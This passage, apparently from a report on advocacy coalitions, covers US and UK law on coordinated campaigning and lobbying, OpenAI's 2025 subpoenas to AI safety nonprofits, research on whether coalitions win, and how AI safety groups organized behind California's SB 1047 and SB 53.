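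The Court overruled its 2001 decision, which had upheld the limits partly because a donor could otherwise get around the cap on gifts to a candidate by giving a larger sum to the party. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the majority now accepts restrictions on campaign money only to prevent the exchange of official favors for contributions or the appearance of such deals. The majority thought other rules dealt with this well enough. Candidates may accept only limited contributions, a gift to a party that the donor directs to a candidate counts toward that candidate's limit, and parties must disclose their donors.

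Akin Gump points out that the decision doesn't let super PACs, PACs or individuals coordinate with candidates. It also leaves the limits on gifts to parties in place. A party can now plan an entire advertising campaign with its candidate, while an advocacy group's super PAC has to plan separately from both. Donors who want their money spent on the candidate's own plan therefore have more reason to give to the party, up to those limits.

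The same reasoning could support a challenge to the remaining restrictions, since the Court has rejected "undue influence" as a justification for them. But the Court would have to go much further to let a super PAC spend money under a candidate's direction. Donors may give a super PAC any amount, so allowing this would make the limit on contributions to candidates nearly meaningless.

Groups that are unsure of the rules can't currently get an advisory opinion from the FEC. The agency needs four commissioners to issue one or to approve an enforcement action, and it had two at the start of December 2026. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that a Senate committee had just sent two nominees to the full Senate. The agency had a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year deadline for bringing them. Some violators will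 probably escape enforcement, but a group that breaks the rules now could still face it if the commission regains a quorum and reaches the case within five years.

### Joint lobbying and boycotts

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices or to divide a market between them. Advocacy groups that divide up states for lobbying aren't dividing a market, because lobbying in a state isn't selling a product there. Antitrust law allows even competing businesses to lobby together.

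In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued a group of railroads that had hired a publicity firm to campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The firm had made much of the material look as if it came from independent citizens' groups. The Supreme Court disapproved of the deception but ruled unanimously that the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, doesn't stop people from jointly asking the government for a law, even if their aim is to ruin a competitor.

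In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court applied the same rule to requests to executive officials. A union and large coal companies had allegedly pressed the Secretary of Labor for a minimum wage that small companies selling coal to a government agency could not afford. The Court held that such lobbying was lawful even if it was part of a wider plan to drive out the small companies. It later extended the protection to requests to courts and regulatory agencies.

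The protection doesn't cover a sham, in which someone uses a government process itself to injure a competitor and doesn't care about the result. For example, a company might file repeated baseless objections to delay a competitor's license. This exception poses little risk to advocacy groups that want the ruling they ask for.

Boycotts raise harder legal questions because participants apply economic pressure instead of just asking for a law. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped buying from white merchants to demand integrated schools, Black police officers and courteous treatment, among other things. The merchants sued the NAACP and many of the boycotters, and a state court awarded them about $1.25 million. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), ruling that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent boycott. The merchants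 could recover only losses caused by violence or threats, and only from the people responsible.

Eight years later, in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Court refused to protect a boycott by lawyers. In 1983 about 100 private lawyers in Washington, DC, regularly represented poor defendants for $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour outside it. They had lobbied for a raise without success, so they agreed to take no new cases until they got one. The city raised the rate to $35 within two weeks. The Court ruled that the boycott was price-fixing. Better pay might well have improved the defense of poor people, but the lawyers were competitors who had jointly withheld their services to raise their own income. They could lawfully have kept lobbying together.

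Most coalition work remains legal under these cases. A group of clinics may jointly ask a state for higher Medicaid payments but may not agree to turn patients away until the state agrees. The antitrust agencies also treat nonprofits as competitors for workers, so an agreement between coalition members on salaries, or a promise not to hire from one another, could be illegal even if the groups share a cause.

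Advertiser boycotts don't fit neatly into either line of cases. Advertisers compete with one another, like the lawyers in Washington, but they may be withholding their money to avoid association with offensive material rather than to get a lower price. In August 2024 the social media company X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several of its members, accusing them of using a joint initiative on brand safety, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, to organize a boycott. The federation closed the initiative within days and said the lawsuit had drained its resources.

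In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had reported on ads appearing beside extremist posts on X. A federal judge blocked the demand in August, finding that it was probably retaliation for the reporting, and the FTC appealed. In June the agency also allowed the advertising company Omnicom to buy a large competitor, on condition that Omnicom not join agreements to steer advertising away from publishers over their political views.

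By the end of 2025, neither the X lawsuit nor the demand to Media Matters had led to a finding that an advocacy group broke antitrust law by criticizing a platform or urging companies to leave it. Such a finding would be hard to reconcile with *Claiborne Hardware*. But the federation closed its initiative without losing a case, so an investigation can end a joint effort that might have been lawful.

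### When a lobbying report must name a coalition member

A coalition can usually lobby Congress under its own name. If it hires a lobbying firm, the firm reports the coalition as its client and doesn't have to list every member. But the Lobbying Disclosure Act requires the firm to name any organization that contributes more than $5,000 toward the lobbying in a quarter and "actively participates" in planning, supervising or controlling it. Before Congress widened this rule in 2007, the reports had to name only organizations that did most of the planning or controlling.

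Choosing the lobbyists, setting legislative priorities or sitting on the committee that makes lobbying decisions counts as active participation, but paying dues, receiving updates and attending general meetings does not, according to guidance from the congressional offices that collect lobbying reports. If a steering committee member pays a coalition $100,000 a year, or $25,000 a quarter, it passes the $5,000 mark when the coalition spends more than a fifth of the quarterly amount on federal lobbying. The member will then probably have to appear in the reports, because steering committees exist to make lobbying decisions, while a group that only signs the coalition's letter will not have to appear.

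A coalition can leave an active member out of its reports if it lists the member on a public website, unless that member does most of the planning or control. The National Association of Manufacturers challenged the 2007 rule because it thought naming active members would expose them to harassment and discourage them from taking part. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2009.

These reports show only part of a division of labor. They cover contact with federal officials and the work that supports it, but not protests, most litigation, or campaigns that ask the public to call Congress. An organization that lobbies with its own staff reports its own spending, but it doesn't have to disclose that it agreed with five allies on which senators each would lobby.

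### Joint campaigning in the United Kingdom

Under British election law, outside groups that spend money under a common plan must each count the combined total as their own spending. The rule applies during the regulated period, usually the year before a general election, and only to activities that seem intended to influence how people vote.

Suppose three UK charities each spend £6,000 on leaflets under a common plan. Each must count the full £18,000 spent by the group. At the 2024 general election, campaigners had to register if they spent more than £10,000. None of the three would have had to register for separate campaigns, but the common plan takes them all over the threshold. To reduce the burden, the law lets one registered lead campaigner report for small partners. In the United States, each charity would count only its own £6,000, however closely the three worked together.

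Britain limits what outside campaigners may spend, so it adds together the spending of those that coordinate. Without this rule, one rich campaign could split into ten and spend ten times the limit. The United States lets outside groups spend without limit, so it has less reason to add their spending together.

The Electoral Commission, which enforces the British law, says that agreeing which areas to cover or which voters to target probably counts as joint campaigning. Signing a joint letter or discussing common interests without coordinating activity probably doesn't. The rule therefore mainly affects groups that divide the work.

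The Electoral Commission applied a similar rule for referendums to Vote Leave, the official campaign to take Britain out of the European Union in 2016. Vote Leave paid about £675,000 to a data company for work attributed to BeLeave, a small youth campaign whose founder had registered as a separate campaigner. In 2018 the commission found that the two had worked under a common plan. The payment put Vote Leave almost £500,000 over its £7 million spending limit, and the commission fined it £61,000.

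### Private messages in a lawsuit

American groups may not have to publish their plans, but the other side in a lawsuit can demand them through discovery. Discovery also extends to people who aren't parties to the case, who can be subpoenaed to produce documents or testify.

*Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, the federal challenge to California's ban on same-sex marriage, produced the main ruling on campaign strategy. The couples who sued asked ProtectMarriage.com, the group behind the ban, for its internal messages about strategy and advertising, hoping to show that the campaign had appealed to prejudice. The trial judge ordered the group to hand over many of them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, blocked the order in a ruling issued in December 2009 and amended in January 2010.

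The court reasoned that people will talk less freely about politics if their opponents may later read what they said. It set out a two-step test. The group first has to show that disclosure would probably lead to harassment, drive members away, or otherwise discourage people from associating, but it doesn't need to prove that anyone has already been harassed. The side that wants the messages then has to show that they are highly relevant, that its request is narrow, and that it can't get the information elsewhere. The court weighs the two interests, so the protection isn't absolute.

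It covers only private communications within the core group that works out a campaign's strategy and messages. A fundraising letter to thousands of supporters isn't private, so it isn't covered.

For coalitions, the important question is whether the core group can include people from several organizations. This question came up within months, when the defenders of the ban demanded messages from groups that had campaigned against it, including the ACLU. The trial judge decided that the privilege didn't protect messages between separate organizations. The Ninth Circuit said it had no jurisdiction over the groups' appeal, but noted that its earlier ruling had not excluded a core group spanning several organizations. A coalition's steering committee therefore has a reasonable argument for keeping its messages private, though a court might reject it.

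### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, the AI company OpenAI tried to obtain messages from groups that were campaigning against some of its plans. Musk had helped start OpenAI in 2015 and later founded a competitor. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) describes his claim that OpenAI betrayed its founding mission as a public charity when it took billions of dollars from Microsoft and planned to operate for profit. Several nonprofits had also criticized this restructuring.

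One of them was Encode, an AI safety group that had also helped write SB 53, a California bill requiring AI companies to disclose more about safety. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI separately subpoenaed Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in early August, while the legislature was considering the bill. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home.

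After Calvin publicly described the subpoenas in October, other groups came forward. That month, The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* counted at least seven nonprofits that had received them, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the San Francisco Foundation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Ekō. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, had also received one.

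OpenAI wanted to know who funded Encode and whether Encode had been in touch with Musk. It also asked Calvin for his messages about SB 53 to California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The Midas Project's director, Tyler Johnston, said the company asked his group for all its communications with journalists, lawmakers, former employees and other advocacy groups. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* describes the demands and the replies.

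Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He said using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was normal, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only commented on how to fit it with other standards. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the groups kept avoiding questions about who funded them and whether those funders owned shares in competitors.

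Calvin answered that Musk didn't fund Encode, had nothing to do with SB 53 and had never spoken to the group. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Johnston said that if the company had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish." He suspected that OpenAI wanted either to learn whom it needed to win over or to overwhelm his group with paperwork while officials in California and Delaware considered the restructuring.

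OpenAI had some basis for asking about Musk, because Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to block the restructuring and he had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But a list of funders would have answered most of its questions about him. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages to students about a safety bill in a dispute over its duties as a charity. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, thought the company had real reason to worry about Musk but publicly criticized the subpoenas, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that speaking up might put his whole career at risk.

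No court seems to have decided whether Encode had to comply. Under federal rules, someone who objects to a document subpoena in time doesn't have to produce anything unless the other side gets a court order. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin said that he had objected to handing over Encode's private communications and that OpenAI never replied. He also said that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI for its conduct in discovery against Musk. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that in late August a magistrate judge temporarily blocked further discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and any part Meta had played in it. That ruling concerned the lawsuit and didn't settle whether the subpoenas to nonprofits were valid.

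The *Perry* privilege might not have protected much of what OpenAI wanted. Musk's case was in a California federal court, so the Ninth Circuit's test applied, and Encode had a good claim to protect its internal strategy messages. Its messages to legislators and former OpenAI employees were not internal, and courts have not settled whether messages to allied groups can count as internal. For messages sent outside Encode, its better argument was that they had little to do with Musk's lawsuit.

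The subpoenas still burdened the groups. Encode's lawyers worked for free, but a group without free counsel might have had to pay thousands of dollars just to object properly. Johnston told NBC News that insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of its subpoena. Staff also had to spend time responding during the campaigns that OpenAI was asking about. California enacted SB 53 in September anyway, and OpenAI completed its restructuring in October, so it is unclear from either outcome whether the subpoenas had any effect.

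A subpoena to one organization can expose the plans of all the others that wrote to it. Lawyers for different groups can often share legal advice confidentially when their clients have a common legal interest, but that confidentiality doesn't cover ordinary discussions of lobbying or publicity. Once a group expects a lawsuit or has received a subpoena, deleting messages can bring penalties for destroying evidence. Groups are safer if they decide beforehand which discussions to keep to a few people, which to hold by telephone, and how long to keep routine email.

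| Activity | Governing rule | Safe practice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on bills, targets and tasks | The First Amendment generally protects it | Plan freely, but keep each group within its own tax limits |
| Dividing election ads among outside groups | The three-part test covers contact with candidates and parties, not among outside groups | Keep campaign agents and private campaign information out of the meeting |
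| Asking a candidate about a bill | The FEC allows answers about policy | Don't discuss campaign plans or advertising |
| Following a candidate's published requests | The FEC has treated posts to a general audience as lawful | Use only public information, write the ad independently and keep a dated copy of the page |
| Planning paid canvassing with a candidate | The 2024 advisory opinion, which faces a lawsuit | Match the facts in the opinion, charge market price for data and wall off the advertising staff |
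| Lobbying jointly with competitors | *Noerr* and *Pennington* protect it | Ask for something the group really wants from the government |
| Boycotting a company | *Claiborne Hardware* protects nonviolent political boycotts; *Trial Lawyers* forbids competitors to use them to raise their own pay | Avoid threats, and don't let competitors bargain over their own prices |
| Paying for a coalition's federal lobbying | The report must name active participants that give over $5,000 a quarter, with an exception for some that a website lists | Track contributions and who makes lobbying decisions |
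| Dividing campaign work in a UK election | Each participant counts all the spending under a common plan | Add up the spending before agreeing, and choose a lead campaigner |
| Writing to allies about strategy | *Perry* protects a core group, perhaps across organizations | Keep the group small and assume a court may read the rest |
| Answering a subpoena | Federal discovery rules allow timely objections | Preserve documents, call a lawyer and object before the deadline |

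## What studies across many campaigns find

American law leaves groups mostly free to plan together, but planning takes time and reduces their independence. Determining whether it is worthwhile would require comparing what coordinated groups achieve with what the same groups would have achieved separately with the same money. The evaluators of the health reform and marriage campaigns couldn't make this comparison because each campaign happened only once. Researchers with data on many campaigns can at least compare those in which groups worked together with those in which they didn't.

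### What two groups gain by combining

*Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare groups that lobby separately with groups that form a coalition. In the model, two groups want somewhat different policies, and each can pay for research on whether a proposal is good. The policymaker cares only about quality and keeps the existing policy unless the evidence is strong enough. If the groups form a coalition, they must back the same proposal.

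Suppose the policymaker needs two favorable findings. Groups that work separately both pay for research from the start. In a coalition, one group goes first, and the other does its research only if the first result is favorable, because an unfavorable one means they have already lost. In Dodyk's illustrations, research costs each group 0.1, and getting its ideal policy is worth 1. A proposal has a 25% chance of being good, which a favorable finding raises to 60% and an unfavorable one lowers to 10%. These figures imply that 30% of findings are favorable, because 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%. The second group therefore spends 0.03 on average instead of 0.1, and the pair spends 0.13 instead of 0.2, about a third less.

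When one favorable finding is enough to persuade a policymaker, coalition partners can keep unfavorable findings to themselves, and the policymaker can't tell whether they hid a result or never looked for one. Groups that lobby separately reveal what they find because they compete for the policymaker's approval. Coalitions may therefore win more often with worse policies, so a coalition's success is not evidence that the policy was good.

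### Size, breadth and winning

Lobbyists rank coalitions among their best tactics, according to Dodyk, but the first researchers to look for a link between coalitions and success found none or a negative one. Later researchers mostly found that coalitions do better under certain conditions.

In *Lobbying and policy change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues examined 98 issues in Washington and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns did not change policy. They picked the issues at random, so their sample includes obscure failures that no one would write a history of. The 60% figure is a useful baseline, but it doesn't show whether groups that coordinated did better than groups that didn't. Success is also hard to measure, because a group defending the existing policy wins when nothing changes.

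Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) noted that lobbyists rarely lobby alone, and found that policymakers responded to the overall structure of a conflict, not to the resources of individual groups. In Dodyk's summary, coalitions that included government officials were likely to succeed in Congress.

Several researchers have studied federal rulemaking, in which an agency proposes a regulation, collects public comments and may then revise it. Nelson and Yackee (2012; also summarized by Dodyk) found that coalitions were influential when their members agreed on a position and some members could supply technical information. The second condition suggests a division of labor, because those members do something the others can't, though they may do it without anyone having assigned them the job.

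Dwidar's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021) analyzed comments that several organizations had signed together, on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favored recommendations from coalitions that contained different kinds of organizations, but not from coalitions dominated by business. Dodyk reports that partisan diversity also predicted influence, while the summary from Dwidar's university says that agencies did not favor bipartisan coalitions. A shared comment shows that organizations acted together, but not who researched it, who drafted it or who only signed.

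In Congress, too, the variety of a bill's supporters seems to matter more than their number. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, the political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz introduced his work on which bills committees consider. He found that committees were more likely to consider a bill if varied interests supported it, but that consideration had little association with the number of supporters or their campaign contributions. His data came from a nonprofit that recorded groups' public positions on only about a fifth of bills and tended to choose prominent ones. A committee can also consider a bill and then let it die.

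Data released in 2026 give some idea of the size of these effects in California's legislature, where committee staff list the organizations that write in for or against each bill. Across 33,176 bills from 1997 to 2018, each additional supporter, net of opponents, was associated with 1–3% higher odds of passage. Having nearly the widest possible mix of supporters, rather than only one kind, was associated with 20–25% higher odds. For a bill with a 60% chance of passing, ten more supporters would raise the predicted chance to about 62–67%, and the wide mix would raise it to 64–65%. Coalitions that were both very large and very varied gained less than these two figures combined would suggest.

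Bills backed by groups representing racial minorities gained even less from having supporters who were both numerous and varied. This penalty was not statistically significant among the quarter of bills whose supporters had most often taken the same side before. Practice at working together may have helped those supporters, but groups can take the same side for years without speaking. The penalty may also have persisted but been harder to detect, because estimates from a quarter of the bills are less precise.

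*When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) examined whether 122 coalitions got the policies they wanted on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions that mixed interests, such as business and nonprofit groups, did significantly better than more uniform ones on issues that drew a lot of lobbying, but worse on quieter issues. Junk suggests that policymakers worry more about a backlash when many groups are watching, and that the members of a mixed coalition then have more reason to overcome their differences. Her summary for the journal doesn't give the size of the effects.

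These studies all examine which groups allied with each other, and most cover little of what the allies did. Junk's *Co-operation as currency* comes closer to measuring coordination. It uses a survey about lobbying on 50 issues in five European countries, and covers active cooperation such as sharing information and coordinating strategy. In LSE's *Success through cooperation* (2019), she argues that cooperating can help a group much as spending more of its own money would, although partners that invest different amounts may not benefit equally. But she measured influence as lobbyists perceived it, and lobbyists who spent months in joint meetings may be inclined to think the meetings helped.

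### The collective impact study

Outside lobbying, a method called collective impact asks organizations to divide the work explicitly. As John Kania and Mark Kramer described it in 2011, organizations from different sectors agree to work together on one social problem, such as homelessness. They are supposed to have a common agenda, shared measurements, regular communication and "mutually reinforcing activities," meaning that each partner does its own part of a joint plan. They also need a backbone, a central staff that convenes the partners, supports their working groups and keeps the work in line with the plan. A good backbone mostly helps the partners do the work instead of doing it for them. It closely resembles the separate administrative body in Provan and Kenis's theory of networks.

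Stachowiak, Akey and colleagues at the research firms ORS Impact and Spark Policy Institute studied 25 of these initiatives in the United States and Canada for *When Collective Impact Has an Impact* (2018). They chose the sites from more than 200 submissions, requiring each to have operated for over three years and to have at least two of the five elements in place. Twenty of the 25 could document an improvement in what they were working on, such as graduation rates or the number of homeless veterans.

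The researchers visited eight sites and used a technique called process tracing to judge how much the method had contributed. For each site they drew a chain of causes from the backbone and the other elements to early changes such as new partnerships, then to changes in institutions, and finally to the documented improvement. Participants corrected the chain and discussed other possible causes. The researchers then rated each link by the strength of the evidence for it and whether something else could explain the result. In one case, people had been working on the problem since the 1980s. The researchers rejected this earlier work as an explanation because it had made little progress until the backbone arrived with leadership and funding. They may well have been right, but this doesn't separate the effect of coordination from that of money.

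Stachowiak and colleagues concluded that collective impact had "undoubtedly contributed" to the improvement at all eight sites. They found no plausible alternative explanation at three sites, which dealt with homelessness in Los Angeles, teenage pregnancy in Milwaukee and a polluted river in Virginia. At the other five, they judged the method necessary but not sufficient. One of the five, a coalition working to reduce teenage substance use in rural Massachusetts, said that state and national trends explained about 80% of the variation in the reductions that teenagers reported.

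All eight sites succeeded, but the researchers had picked them partly because each had a verified improvement, had all five elements in place and had a plausible link between the two. They originally planned to trace two unsuccessful sites as well, but replaced them with two more successful ones because they thought the unsuccessful sites had probably just needed more time. A study of only successful sites can't show how often the same method fails. Most of the evidence also came from insiders, and Spark had served as a backbone for several initiatives. The researchers disclosed all this, and they say that they didn't compare collective impact with other approaches or try to prove that it caused the improvements.

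In a rough comparison, the five sites without a documented improvement averaged 2.1 out of 3 for how fully they had adopted the method, while the successful sites averaged 2.6. But those five sites were also younger, at five to eight years old, while the eight visited sites averaged 14 years.

The results on mutually reinforcing activities are the most relevant to division of labor. Thirteen of the 25 sites got the top rating, which required partners to commit to particular actions in a shared plan and hold one another to them. Among the eight sites visited, those with the top rating tended to have strong leaders and partners from many sectors. The researchers report no link between this rating and better results. They did find a link between a common agenda and policy influence. The agenda was well developed at 86% of the sites that reported influencing policy and at 50% of the others. However,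 this difference reflects only a few sites, and partners can agree on a goal without dividing the work.

NNSI (2024), a research group at Northwestern University, criticized earlier work on collective impact for relying on perceptions of success. It set out instead to judge education networks by district-wide results for fourth- and eighth-grade reading and high school graduation.

### When likely winners attract coalitions

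The reasons groups choose to work together may also affect whether they win. Suppose coordination has no effect. Of 200 campaigns, 100 are winnable and succeed 70% of the time, and 100 are long shots and succeed 20%. Groups prefer to join forces where they expect to win, so they coordinate on 80 of the winnable campaigns and 20 of the long shots. The coordinated campaigns would then succeed 60% of the time and the others 30%, even though coordination made no difference.

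| | Groups coordinate | Groups work separately |
|---|---|---|
| Winnable campaigns | 56 wins out of 80 | 14 wins out of 20 |
| Long shots | 4 wins out of 20 | 16 wins out of 80 |
| All campaigns | 60% win | 30% win |

Someone who saw only the last row would think that coordination doubled the chance of success. This is selection bias.

The bias can also make useful coordination look harmful. Suppose coordination raises every campaign's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, but groups coordinate mostly on hard campaigns, choosing 80 long shots and only 20 winnable ones. They could then win 40% of the campaigns they coordinate on and 60% of the rest. This bias could be why the earliest researchers found no benefit.

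Both patterns are realistic. Heaney and Leifeld argue that groups may contribute more to a bipartisan coalition if they see bipartisanship as a sign that it will succeed. HCAN's founders began planning because they expected the Democrats to win the 2008 election. *Lobbying makes (strange) bedfellows*, a study of 72 policies the European Commission initiated between 2008 and 2010, treats the need for influence, the need to keep an organization going and the circumstances of each policy as reasons to join a coalition. At least the need for influence and the policy's circumstances could easily affect the outcome too.

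Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. Van Dyke and Amos cite a study of protests against free-market reforms in five Latin American countries, where movements did better if activists had formed broad coalitions. But activists may have found it easier both to form a coalition and to win when the government was already losing support.

Researchers can compare campaigns on similar issues, but lobbyists know things that never get into a dataset, such as what a committee chair has promised in private. Haeder and Yackee used a selection model, a statistical correction that accounts for how cases came to be in the sample, to study lobbying over more than 1,500 federal regulations during White House review. But to correct for groups' choice of when to coordinate, a researcher would need something that made them more likely to do so but had no other effect on winning, such as two groups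 happening to rent offices in the same building. Such accidents are hard to find in large numbers.

### Names on a list and the work behind them

Researchers usually identify a coalition by what its members do in public, such as signing a comment or writing a letter, though some of those members will have done nothing else. This method can also miss private coordination. Rick Garcia's tip to Queer Nation in Chicago, for example, left no public trace, so researchers would have counted his group and the protesters as working separately.

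Errors in classifying campaigns as coordinated or uncoordinated tend to make real effects look smaller. Suppose campaigns win 60% of the time with coordination and 40% without it, and there are equal numbers of each. If researchers misclassify a fifth of each group, they will find success rates of 56% and 44%, so a 20-point benefit will look like 12 points.

*Policy Influence* uses more careful measures. It identifies lobbying coalitions in agency rulemaking through computer analysis of texts, then checks by hand whether each coalition got what it wanted in a random sample of rules. It also examines whether public pressure campaigns help lobbyists succeed, which concerns the effect of adding outside pressure to inside lobbying rather than adding more names to a coalition. Even a reliable answer wouldn't show whether the campaigners and lobbyists had planned their roles together.

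Rafael Labanino notes that only a few authors have systematically studied how coalition-building affects lobbying success. Junk called the success of active coalitions a blind spot, and more recent work has done little to address it. For their 2025 review, *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation*, Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues started with over 700 articles on a leading theory of how coalitions shape policy and narrowed them to 45. They examined what leads organizations to coordinate, such as shared beliefs and trust, and assumed that coordination helps change policy.

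The existing findings therefore bear on division of labor to very different degrees:

| Evidence | What researchers recorded | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Dwidar, Junk on diversity, Lorenz | Which kinds of groups were on the same side | Breadth |
| California bills | Letters for and against, and groups' past positions | Numbers and breadth |
| Junk on cooperation | Whether groups worked together | Coordination, but not who did what |
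| Nelson and Yackee | Agreement, and members with technical information | Partly division of labor |
| Stachowiak and colleagues | Whether partners committed to tasks and did them | Division of labor, but no link to results |
| Jones and colleagues, 14 protests | Whether one group planned while others mobilized | Division of labor, but only its effect on turnout |

### How to test assigned roles

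To isolate the effect of assigned roles, researchers would have to vary only whether roles are assigned. A funder could make this possible by supporting campaigns for the same tenant-protection law in many cities. Each city would have a lobbying group, a legal group and a protest group, and each type of group would have the same budget in every city. The three groups would meet monthly with a facilitator. In half the cities, chosen at random, the facilitator would also have them write down who will do what and by when, and would follow up. In the other half, the groups would share information and then choose their own work.

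Groups in both halves of the study have to meet. If only the groups with assigned roles met, researchers couldn't tell whether the roles or the meetings had helped. They could estimate the effect of meetings alone by adding a third set of cities where the groups don't meet.

Each campaign would record its goal beforehand, so nobody could later claim that a weak compromise had been the aim. The groups would log their work every week, so researchers could count the jobs that nobody did and those that two groups did. People who didn't know which cities had assigned roles would then compare each law with the original goal. Researchers would have to keep every city in the half where the lottery put it, even if its groups ignored their roles. Dropping those cities would bring back selection bias, because groups may be more likely to stick to a plan when the campaign is going well.

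The main obstacle to testing whether assigned roles help is the number of campaigns required. If 30% of campaigns normally win and assigned roles raised that to 45%, researchers would need about 160 cities with assigned roles and 160 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If roles raised the rate to 50%, researchers would still need about 90 cities in each group. Few movements run that many similar campaigns at once. Results from city councils also might not apply to Congress.

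A smaller trial could still show whether assigning roles leaves fewer jobs undone, because the logs would provide many observations from each campaign instead of a single win or loss. It wouldn't prove that doing those jobs changes votes. But if groups that only shared information left just as few jobs undone, the funder could stop paying someone to assign them.

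## How AI safety groups have built legislative coalitions

Nobody has run such a trial on AI safety groups, which try to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm and have been dividing up legislative work for only a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on interviews with anonymous supporters of the California bill, attributes the bill's defeat partly to inexperience, since opponents had spent decades building political influence while "our side hasn't even existed that long."

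### Who does what

Redwood Research, Apart Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI do technical AI safety research. The Center for AI Safety also does research, and the separate lobbying group it set up, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, has helped write legislation. Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsor state bills, while Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington. The Midas Project and AI Lab Watch track what AI companies promise and do. The Future of Life Institute runs public campaigns, and PauseAI organizes protests.

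Most of these roles seem to have emerged much as the niches in Chicago did, with each group doing what it was good at. The Action Fund owes its role partly to politicians. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an article hostile to the group, quotes Nathan Calvin, one of the group's lawyers, as saying that policymakers kept asking the center for help and that the center wanted an organization that could do more direct policy work.

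Groups have explicitly agreed on a few tasks. Ekō, an online campaigning group, says the people behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a 2026 statement of principles, asked it to build mass support for the text. Ekō's *Pro Human Declaration* sets a target of one million signers, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), also by Ekō, states the aim of running the largest public campaign on AI in history.

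The Center for AI Safety has also been collecting signatures. It promised to deliver Team Human's petition, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the fall of 2026. Online creators with more than 300 million subscribers lead the petition. Team Human wants a global slowdown through international agreements, while Ekō asks people to endorse a broader set of principles. The two petitions may also reach different people, but this looks like duplication that a short conversation could have reduced.

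### SB 1047 and its three sponsors

In California, an outside organization can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and finding supporters. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, the bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and the progressive group Economic Security California Action.

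The Action Fund supplied technical expertise, though accounts differ on how much. Pirate Wires claims that the center drafted the bill "in all but name," while Astral Codex Ten only guesses that it gave technical advice. Encode brought young activists and recruited more than 100 members of SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union. According to the policy writer Dean Ball, some of those actors supported the bill even though they dismissed the risk of an AI catastrophe.

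Economic Security California Action contributed the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster where academics and others could train AI models without needing venture capital. The proposal had little to do with preventing catastrophes. Astral Codex Ten assumes that someone made a deal to include both the safety groups' proposals and this one in the same bill. If so, the sponsors must have talked, and the deal gave a group with other priorities a reason to work on AI safety.

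California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9. Californians favored it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models and ignored how risky their uses were. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, responded jointly in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

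Astral Codex Ten finds Newsom's reasons unbelievable and suspects that he was repaying wealthy donors such as the investor Ron Conway, who lobbied against the bill. That is partly guesswork by the losing side. Whatever his motive, the sponsors had technical advice, youth activism, a union's support and a popular bill, but no way to influence Newsom, the only person who could stop it.

### What changed in SB 53

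After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to report on regulating the most advanced models, and they published their report in June 2025. In July, Encode AI (2025) welcomed Wiener's amendments to a new bill, SB 53, which drew on the report. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Action Fund. The new team kept some of the old one's experience through Calvin, who had spoken for the Action Fund in a California State Senate press release on SB 1047 and was Encode's general counsel by 2025. OpenAI subpoenaed him while the legislature was considering SB 53.

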